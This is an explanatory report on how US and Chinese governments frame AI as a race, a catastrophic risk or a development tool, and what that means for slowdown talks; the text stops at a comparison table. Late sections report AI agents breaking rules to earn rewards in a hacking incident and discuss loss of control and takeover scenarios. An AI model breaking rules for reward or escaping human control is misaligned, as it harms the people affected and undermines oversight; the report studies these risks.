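# How the United States and China describe AI, and how this shapes slowdown proposals and negotiations

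## What a national framing is, who speaks for each country, and how to read the sources

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their governments describe the technology in different words. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency announced a "dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

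American officials often describe AI as a race against China, and some of the Americans who build it add that it could end in catastrophe. Chinese officials mostly describe it as an input to industry and part of a country's right to develop, and they treat losing control of it as one risk among several. These differences affect whether the two governments could agree to a slowdown, meaning a deliberate limit, short of a ban, on how fast the most capable models improve. Officials who disagree about what AI is will probably also disagree about the purpose of such a limit.

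### Framing, and what it is not

Framing means choosing how to describe something, which makes some problems and remedies look natural and others odd. The standard academic definition, from Entman's *Framing* (1993), is selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) to promote a certain view of what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame and what people should do. In his example, American reporters who used the Cold War frame presented civil wars abroad as problems, named communist rebels as their source, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors, and commended American support for the other side.

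Wording alone can greatly change what people choose. Entman described an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of subjects chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In that group, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group read that 400 people would die under the same certain option, and only 22 percent chose it. Officials who work on AI know far more about it than those subjects knew about an invented disease, so the result applies to them only loosely. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone.

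What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman observed that before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites argued over whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first, and hardly anyone with influence proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A slowdown can drop out of a debate about AI in the same way, because someone who has called AI development a race will find it hard to describe slowing down as anything except losing.

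A framing differs from a policy, which is what a government pays for, forbids, permits or gives up. One framing can serve opposite policies. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, officials under President Joe Biden invoked an AI race with China to justify cutting it off from advanced chips. Under Trump, David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, invoked the same race to argue for spreading American technology as widely as possible, so that the world would run on American hardware and software.

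A framing also does not show what the speaker believes. R. David Edelman, a former Obama White House official, said in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that Americans use the word "race" largely to rationalize policies after the fact. He thought the idea was more deeply built into politics in China, though most accounts of the two countries suggest the reverse.

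Propaganda is an organized effort to persuade, by people who may not care whether the message is true. Framing is broader, since people can frame an issue sincerely and without noticing. The two overlap. Davutoğlu's *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* interprets the AI plans that both governments published in July 2025 as strategic communication, each meant to win support for one side's idea of who should set the rules. That may well be right, but a plan written to impress foreigners can still direct domestic spending.

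### Race, catastrophe, development

Race framing describes AI as a contest between states that one of them will win. It appears in binding American texts such as the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which Trump tied leadership in AI to national security and "dominance across many domains." A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, objects that the race metaphor implies a finish line, a winner and a loser.

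When people name a finish line, it is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is the next step, AI far more capable than people at nearly all such work. There is no agreed test for either. Edelman said in June 2026 that no one would be notified when AGI arrived, and that one could argue some form of it already had.

Trump has since made the vocabulary harder to follow. In late September 2026 he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives the new term the meaning "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. This definition covers even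 a spam filter. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. An American official who says "super intelligence" may therefore mean any AI, while a researcher who writes "superintelligence" as one word almost always means AI beyond human ability.

Catastrophic-risk framing describes AI as a technology that could kill very many people or escape human control. Its central term is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The same person can use this framing and the race framing at different times. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The next day he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War." By late 2026 he was chief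 AI officer at Meta, and Giella quotes him doubting that humanity could keep control of AI systems that improve themselves without constraint.

In the development framing, AI is a means to growth, industrial upgrading and a country's right to develop. The associated term is diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, public services and households. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, said on the same podcast that Chinese leaders are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled." He said they take AI very seriously and want it in factories, hospitals and government offices, but few of them organize their plans around reaching AGI.

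How people judge an American ban on selling advanced AI chips to China depends on how they describe AI. Someone who sees a race worries that China might catch up, and considers the ban a success if it preserves the American lead. Someone worried about catastrophe sees the most capable systems as the danger, whoever builds them. For that person, the ban slows only one builder, so its value depends on whether it allows more time for safety work or makes everyone hurry. In the development framing, the ban withholds an industrial input from a country entitled to grow, and the obvious remedy is for China to make the chips itself.

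This leads easily to the containment reading, the common view in China that American controls and safety proposals serve to hold the country back. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators expected still tighter controls and thought these would only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. Chan partly agrees about the effect. He thinks the controls are slowing Chinese laboratories now but also giving Beijing a strong reason to build a supply chain that Washington cannot restrict.

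These three framings do not cover everything people say about AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos by a group that warns of extinction, an investor who wants AI built as fast as possible, and a research institute concerned with harms already present, such as surveillance and bias. It argues that each story narrows the policies its believers will consider. One manifesto per camp is weak evidence about governments, but the comparison does include present harms, which the race and catastrophe framings leave little room for. The paper also summarizes Bareis and Katzenbach's earlier comparison of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, so American and Chinese officials share more premises than their slogans suggest.

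### Who speaks

The US president speaks through executive orders, fact sheets and social media posts, and cabinet members add their own variations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled much of the AI diplomacy with China, talks about keeping a lead, while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum talks about an "AI arms race." Congress writes the laws, but its members don't share a single position. Giella reports that Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to ignore the new word "SI" except for models near or past human ability, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence altogether. States can also defy the White House, as California did when Governor Gavin Newsom ordered its agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence."

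Outside government, the labs that build frontier models (the most capable at a given time) have money, technical knowledge and a direct stake in the rules. Think tanks supply arguments and often staff. Transformer traces much of the work behind the October 2022 chip controls to a few people who had overlapped at one Washington research center and in the White House science office.

In China, the Communist Party's leadership sets the direction, and the State Council, the government's executive branch, turns it into instructions for ministries and provinces. Technical ministries and standards bodies work out the details, citing their superiors. *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), CSET's English translation of Chinese guidelines for AI standards, opens by invoking directives of the Party Central Committee and the State Council. The Foreign Ministry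 addresses other governments. State media such as Xinhua and the *People's Daily* publish what the leadership wants known.

Chinese companies and scholars can speak more freely than officials. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI, which the State Council has not made a national goal. Scholars also meet foreign counterparts in Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts who cannot commit their governments. Even the official record is varied. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of 40 government documents since 2017, includes a safety framework, a consultation on limiting technology exports and guidance on protecting employment as AI spreads, all from the autumn of 2026. A reader could quote any one of these as "China's view," though each covers only part of the government's policy.

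### Which texts carry weight

The table ranks the main kinds of text, heaviest first.

| Kind of text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Binding instruments | Statutes, executive orders, export rules | Laws, regulations, directives of the Party leadership and the State Council |
| Plans and technical guidance | White House strategies, agency guidance | Ministry plans, standards, safety frameworks |
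| Official statements | Fact sheets, readouts (a government's own account of a meeting), press briefings | Readouts, Foreign Ministry briefings |
| Personal remarks by officials | Interviews, social media posts | Speeches and articles by individual officials |
| Commentary | Company essays, think-tank reports, newspaper opinion | State-media commentary, company statements, scholars' articles |

The table's order is rough. A president's post can announce a policy before any agency has written it down, and a speech by Xi outranks most ministry plans. For Chinese documents, the ranking is most certain at the top. *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication*, a study of nearly 5,000 central directives issued between 1978 and 2017, ranks them above every other formal message in the bureaucracy because they carry the authority of the whole central leadership. In some directives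 the leadership states plainly what local officials may do, in some it sets prohibitions, and in others it is deliberately vague so that officials can experiment. Vague language in a Chinese text is therefore poor evidence that Beijing does not care about the subject.

Even a binding document contains statements that impose no obligations. In the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump attributes America's lead partly to its refusal of "overly burdensome regulation." The phrase appears in the statement of purpose, which gives the president's reasons for the order, and the instructions to agencies come later.

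Translation can also mislead. The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, reads more naturally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence," as Transformer points out, and suggests wide usefulness more than a historic threshold. A translator who writes "AGI" can make a routine line about broadly useful software sound like a bid for supremacy. The word "opinions" can make instructions sound like advice. In 2025 the State Council addressed its AI adoption program, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), to every province and ministry as "opinions." OODA Loop's *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI*, a trade-press analysis hostile to Beijing, rightly warns that such opinions work as instructions.

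Texts that Chinese officials publish in English need separate handling because they are written for foreigners. In May 2026 the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two countries should work together so that AI serves human progress and the "common welfare of the international community," according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). His statement is good evidence of how Beijing wishes to appear, but not of what a provincial governor has orders to do. Scholars at Tsinghua University introduced Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* with nearly the same sentence about "constructive exchanges" between the two presidents that Guo had used, so the two texts should not count as independent evidence.

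Censorship makes silence hard to interpret. If the *People's Daily* rarely mentions loss of control, its editors may consider the subject unimportant or too sensitive, or they may be waiting for the leadership to take a position. *China's Domestic Politics and Editorial Control over Foreign News Coverage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines three decades of the newspaper with domestic politics in view, a reminder that an article about America may really be about an argument inside China. Close reading is still worthwhile, because several people have probably reviewed an unusual phrase before it appears in an authoritative outlet. Alice Miller argued in the Hoover Institution's *China Leadership Monitor* that the assumptions behind the old methods of reading controlled media still hold despite the great changes in Chinese publishing.

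Lobbying distorts the American record more than censorship does. In its comments on the administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every request to it, from faster construction of data centers to looser copyright rules. Critics of the race story also have backers. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also paid for some of the think-tank work the article describes. These interests are a reason to look for the same claim from someone with nothing to gain by it, though they don't make the claim false.

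### Three tests

No single text is enough to establish which framing a government acts on, so it helps to compare what its officials say at home, what they say abroad, and what they do through spending, law and concessions.

Trump's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" is a simple example of a change in framing with hardly any policy behind it so far. He ordered every agency to adopt the new term and called people who still use the old one the enemy. His staff also put the new term into the name of the talks with China. But almost nothing changed in law, because the order gave the new term the old term's statutory meaning. Giella found that even the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an American initiative on the AI supply chain, presents the project as work on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down.

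For China, comparing statements made at home with statements made abroad tends to reveal more. Davutoğlu calls the Chinese plan of July 2025 "globalist in rhetoric" and notes that the state keeps tight control over AI inside the country. A government can want both international rules and domestic control, so this difference does not prove bad faith. But it shows why a quotation meant for one audience should not be treated as evidence of what China tells the other.

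Concessions are the strongest evidence in the third test, because a government that gives up chip sales, secrecy or some of its own speed has sacrificed something to back up its words. Even so, a chip ban alone doesn't show whether a government wants to win a race or fears a catastrophe. Spending is also an imperfect guide to the US government's views, because most of the money comes from companies. Chan cited estimates that American spending on data centers and computing would reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027, but that spending reflects what investors and executives expect of AI at least as much as how Washington sees it.

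## How Washington came to speak of a race to AGI and of catastrophe

American talk of an AI race dates from 2017, and AGI was only a small part of it at first. In July of that year China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In September Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever led in AI would lead the world. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites both in its account of growing talk about an AI "arms race," so foreign statements helped prompt this language, even if Americans soon used it most. The review also quotes the Chinese plan's promise of a "safer, more comfortable and convenient society," which presents AI as a means of development.

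American companies soon cited competition with China to argue against limits on their work and to seek government money. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned senators looking into the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal that limits on American work in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. A year earlier, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had privately told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to New Yorker reporting that Transformer summarizes. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

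Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a 2018 defense bill (The Washington Times, 2021). Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. Its members included Safra Catz of Oracle and Andrew Jassy of Amazon (NSCAI, *Final Report Executive Summary*), so executives from companies that sell computing to the government helped write its advice. The commission reported in March 2021 that the United States "must win the AI competition" with China. It asked for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the commission tied the contest to the whole economy and expected the country with the most productive economic base to lead the world.

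The commissioners described a race with no finish line. They wrote that AI was not a single breakthrough like a stealth bomber, and that the race for AI supremacy was unlike the race to the moon. They also argued against ending joint research with China or cutting off all technology trade, as Xu Klein reported in the South China Morning Post. An official who accepted the whole report could still have negotiated with Beijing over particular dangers without feeling that the United States had conceded the race.

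### AGI becomes the finish line

The technology analyst Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that in 2021 and 2022, people working on AI policy went from worrying about anyone misusing advanced AI to worrying about China. They feared that China, as an authoritarian state, might misuse the technology and might also reach AGI first, gaining unspecified advantages. They concluded that Washington should help American companies pursue AGI and should slow China down. The effort to slow China led to the chip export controls of October 2022.

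Some of the people who feared China also feared AI itself. Jason Matheny had studied existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He then served on NSCAI, and Transformer traces the chip controls to him and other officials. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three ideas from his old field became popular in Washington: "short timelines" (AGI is imminent), "fast takeoffs" (it will arrive suddenly) and "decisive strategic advantage" (whoever has it first will dominate permanently).

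It is hard to say how far these ideas drove President Biden's policy. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with his senior officials had come back to China, and that the officials planned each move to keep China from winning. This was the reporters' summary of what unnamed people said as they were leaving office. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, left a clearer official record. In late 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Altman had told officials seven years earlier that China was running such a project.

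### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the race argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI is near.
2. Once AI can do AI research, progress accelerates sharply.
3. Whoever is first gains a lasting strategic advantage.
4. China is trying to be first.
5. So the United States must be first.

Advocates support the first premise mostly with forecasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields could arrive "as early as 2026" (cited in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave 2027 as a plausible date for AGI in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay that became a standard statement of the whole argument. Researchers as a group expected a longer wait. The 2,778 experts in a 2023 survey gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming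 people at nearly all tasks by 2047 (cited in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Expected timelines have shortened quickly since then, and the premise looks much less bold now than it did in 2021.

The second premise describes a feedback loop. Today, the pace of human research limits how fast AI improves. If AI systems did most of the research themselves, each generation could speed up work on the next, and a company with a small lead would pull further ahead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) adds that such systems might also ease shortages of chips and energy by designing better hardware. Rendall and colleagues see an early stage of the loop in the coding agents that AI engineers now use. Skeptics reply that even brilliant ideas would take time to affect economies and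 armies, because they have to go through procurement and production.

The third premise is that a technical lead would give a state power over other states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* explains. He meant an advantage large enough to dominate the world. A state with AI-run weapons research might develop missile defenses that cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, or cyberattacks that stop the rival from retaliating. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months could be enough.

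The premise that a lead in AI would last is probably the weakest of the technical premises. A Lawfare article argues that AI capabilities will spread even faster than weapons did in the past, because digital technology is easy to copy. On this view, a temporary lead is worth little unless the leader uses it to disable the other side permanently, through conquest, destruction or a credible threat of annihilation. The Lowy Institute commentary compares AI to the atomic bomb, on which the American monopoly did not last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. That is evidence against a durable lead under present conditions, but weaker evidence about a period in which AI automates its own development, when race advocates expect the lead to become permanent.

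Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would prevail. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept limits on spreading the technology. Amodei proposed something similar in an October 2024 essay, in which a coalition of democracies would hold the lead and give other countries access to AI's economic benefits if they joined. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that Beijing would then either give in or fall with acceptable losses. They add that a monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States.

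The fourth premise, about Beijing's intentions, is central to the main dispute over the origins of the race story. Advocates of the conclusion must also assume, often without saying so, that Americans could control the system they had built.

### Why the fear of catastrophe grew from the same forecasts

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into doctrines, two of which match the race and catastrophe framings. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect the first builder of superintelligence to overpower everyone else. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect people to lose control of it and, as a result, die out or lose all power. The two groups largely agree about how soon such AI will arrive and how fast it would improve, but disagree about whether its builders could control it.

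This explains why the two framings developed together. Anyone who believes that AGI is close and that progress will then accelerate has reason to fear both China and AI itself, and many people fear both. Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at 10 to 25 percent. Aschenbrenner wrote that there was no particular reason to expect superintelligent systems to keep obeying people unless researchers learned to build in the right constraints. Someone who rejects those premises can usually dismiss both the race to AGI and the extinction warnings, and can worry about jobs, fraud or surveillance instead.

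The warnings reached the general public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May leading scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described that year's debate as a fight between factions, some alarmed about the far future, some about present harms, and others motivated by revenue or national security.

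In practice, the factions overlapped. Amodei told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two or three years. In the same testimony, he argued that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries who did not share the country's values. When Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, launched his framework for AI rules the month before, he warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules itself.

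Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the high point of safety language in federal policy, and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Critics on the left thought it had the wrong priorities. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of existential risk turns the harm AI already does into "background noise," while governments draft risk templates for systems that do not exist. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden said both that AI could create new threats without safeguards and that America had to lead China in developing it.

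Aschenbrenner made the most ambitious attempt to combine the case for racing with the fear of catastrophe. He argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it, slowing down at the dangerous moment to do more safety work. But people who have spent years racing may not want to stop, and their rivals may be too close to let them. In 2025 Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, two of the best-known American promoters of competition with China, made a similar point in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which they published with the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Wang had just told Trump to win the "AI War," but he and his coauthors warned that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. They called the result "global Russian roulette."

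### The turn of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks said R1 proved that Trump was right to revoke the order, because Biden had hampered American firms without asking whether China would do the same to its own. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a new order that made "global AI dominance" the goal. At an AI summit in Paris in February, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

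The White House science office then asked the public what should go into an AI action plan and received more than 10,000 comments (White House, 2025). The best-known is OpenAI's letter of March 2025. Its opening paragraph says that America's AI sector is approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030," and that the right plan can ensure that American-led, democratic AI prevails over authoritarian AI. The date almost certainly comes from China's 2017 plan, which set a goal of leading in AI generally. By mentioning the date in the same sentence as AGI, OpenAI left readers to infer that China was aiming at AGI by 2030. In October, OpenAI (2025) used the same target to argue for more electricity, telling the science office that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States had added 51.

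Other companies made similar arguments in milder language. Google told the government that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition." Anthropic supported the aim of strengthening American dominance and asked for federal agencies that could quickly test powerful models. In *OpenAI #11*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of jingoism but also complained that Anthropic had sidelined existential risk. If he was right, even the company most closely identified with catastrophic risk had judged that the new administration did not want to hear about such risk.

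The administration kept talking about a race but dropped much of the reasoning behind it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." Without imminent AGI, there is no threshold for one country to cross first and no obvious moment when the winner's lead becomes permanent. Officials still talked about winning, and *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title, but like Sacks, they now mostly meant the worldwide use of American technology.

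### The race as an argument against regulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice." He cites many American examples. Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing by saying that the way to beat China was to innovate faster and not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." OpenAI told the science office that state rules could weaken both competitiveness and national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before release. The firm paid for a website to tell Californians that the bill would let China take the lead.

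Abiri accepts, for the sake of argument, that national security comes first. He finds that the idea rests on three assumptions: that speed buys a lasting lead, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that the gain from speed outweighs the danger from unregulated AI. To test the third, he considers cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then biological weapons, and finally AGI that people can't control. In each case, he argues that removing safeguards arms a country's enemies or endangers everyone. He argues that if both governments decide they cannot regulate because the other might not, both end up less safe.

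His case is stronger on the first assumption than on the second. As he acknowledges, much of the research he cites on whether rules help or hinder innovation concerns environmental regulation, and what holds for carmakers may not hold for AI labs. He also calls the security argument "nearly irresistible" when used against regulation, which overstates how well it has worked. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, and supporters warned that China would win without it, but Congress never enacted it.

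The technology industry has since funded groups that make this argument. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political action committee that raised more than $100 million. One of its aims was to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority." The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements with a similar message.

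### Who built the story

The best-known attack on the race story is *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, first circulated in May 2025. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." He disputes the fourth premise, that China is trying to be first to AGI. He does not deny that the two countries compete over AI, and he accepts that AI might at some point let a leader hold its advantage indefinitely.

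A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but he finds that the stronger versions of the story come almost exclusively from the West and do not match how people in China discuss AI. He and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that the actual race to AGI is between American companies, which use the possibility of Chinese AGI to justify it, and that Beijing has made no investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He also points out that many people who tell the story gain from it. Much of the detail comes from his later work with Yi-Ling Liu and others, which Transformer's account draws on. Wang's company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, during the years when Wang was warning Congress about Chinese spending. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers and is now reportedly worth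 more than $1.5 billion.

The financial evidence helps to explain why the story spread, but researchers disagree about who did most to spread it. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) attributes the related idea of an AI cold war mainly to state officials and policy commentators who saw military uses in AI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) blames venture capital, which needs distant, untestable promises to keep money coming in, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test this claim against what governments did. The two explanations may overlap, since Congress created NSCAI and a former technology executive led it.

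"Almost entirely" may also be too strong for race talk in general. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and the Chinese computer scientist Gao Wen describing AI as a "strategic commanding height" in competition between major powers. Neither was speaking of a race to AGI, so this doesn't contradict the narrower claim about AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself gave foreign governments a larger role in 2018, when he and Stephen Cave wrote in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's announcement of ambitious goals.

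His critics have a good reply: a country can be in a race without declaring it. The Lowy Institute commentary, though it doubts that a decisive advantage exists, describes Chinese labs as "doggedly in pursuit" of American models and well placed to follow quickly if Americans reach superintelligence. If the third premise is true, it hardly matters whether Beijing planned to get there first or got there while trying to modernize its factories. Public statements also cannot rule out a secret program. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public," though they add that neither country yet shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The critics' reply is a good reason to watch Chinese capabilities closely, but it does not establish that China would refuse to slow down, which is what people who invoke the race usually want to prove.

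The rhetoric may also create the race it describes. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel forced to compete for superintelligence if it becomes convinced that the United States is doing so. Experts writing for a Cambridge University project said much the same in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. They thought the framing was powerful more because it could fulfill itself than because it was accurate. A little direct evidence comes from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who was at a meeting in Shanghai when the American action plan came out. One Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one remark from one meeting, but it describes a plausible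 way for the rhetoric to create a race. If it does, Ó hÉigeartaigh's critique could go out of date, because a story that was false in 2017 can become true once enough officials in both capitals act on it.

### Catastrophe returns in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could hack into computer systems. The extinction warnings of 2023 were largely about what future systems might do, but this model had already been built. Even officials who had no interest in superintelligence could understand the danger to banks and power grids.

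The race framing persisted alongside this concern. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that spring that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. On this view, American leadership was itself a safety measure. Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. Anthropic also kept both framings. Its 2026 paper on AI leadership called for tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, so that democracies could have a "commanding lead" by 2028 and avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race." This repeats Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead protects against such a race.

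Over the summer, evidence about loss of control became more concrete. In August OpenAI and METR, an independent evaluator, each published an account of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident among the evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules when doing so earns a reward. That month Zuckerberg called in an essay for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." By mid-September, when calls for a slowdown had reached the White House, Trump's position was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

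## Two government plans published in July 2025

The United States and China each published an AI action plan in late July 2025, so readers can compare official wording from the same time. The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on July 23. Three days later, Premier Li Qiang announced China's plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English text as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Despite the similar titles, the US plan mainly directs federal agencies, while the Chinese plan addresses other countries.

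### The American plan

Trump ordered the plan in January 2025 and gave his staff 180 days to write it, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. Three officials signed it: Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, David Sacks, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also acting national security adviser. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan, many of which name a lead agency. The plan was also aimed at foreign buyers. Rubio said the measures would help ensure that "the world continues to run on American technology," Space Daily reported.

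The plan relies mostly on powers the federal government already had and is not itself a law. Trump put parts of it into effect the same day with three executive orders. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing with Kratsios, summarizes the orders. One required the language models that agencies buy to meet tests of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Another created a program to promote exports of American AI, and the third made it easier to get permits for data centers.

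America's AI Action Plan has three parts. Under the first, on innovation, agencies would repeal rules that slow AI down and could limit AI funding for states with restrictive rules. They would also support open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and push hospitals, businesses and the armed forces to use AI more. The second part covers construction of data centers on federal land, a larger power grid and American chip factories. The third, on diplomacy and security, proposes selling packages of American chips, models and software abroad, tightening chip export controls, and testing the most powerful models for national security risks.

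### The Chinese plan

China's plan is much shorter, with a preamble and 13 points. Its legal standing is weak, similar to that of an official statement and well below that of a State Council directive. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* notes that the Shanghai conference issued it, not the Chinese government directly, and China Daily (2025) described it as an initiative of "China and global partners." More than twenty of its sentences contain the words "we need to," but none gives a Chinese ministry a task, a deadline or a budget.

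China wrote its plan for foreign readers. On July 30 its representative at the United Nations sent the plan to the Secretary-General in a formal letter, available in Spanish as the UN General Assembly's *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (2025). Most of the plan's 13 points are about spreading AI. They cover data centers and clean power, AI in farming, factories and hospitals, shared data and open-source software, and help for developing countries. One point is mainly about safety. China Daily described "aligning AI with development goals" as central to the plan's six principles.

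The English version is slightly bolder than the Chinese one. It calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity," while the original, in Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), says only that AI "can also be" such a good. The principle that China Daily singled out is also plainer in Chinese, where it means "development-oriented." The English wording is closer to the language of the UN's development goals, which suits a text meant for UN members.

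### The same questions in both texts

| Question | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| What is AI for? | "Human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" for Americans | "Economic and social development" worldwide, and the UN's 2030 goals |
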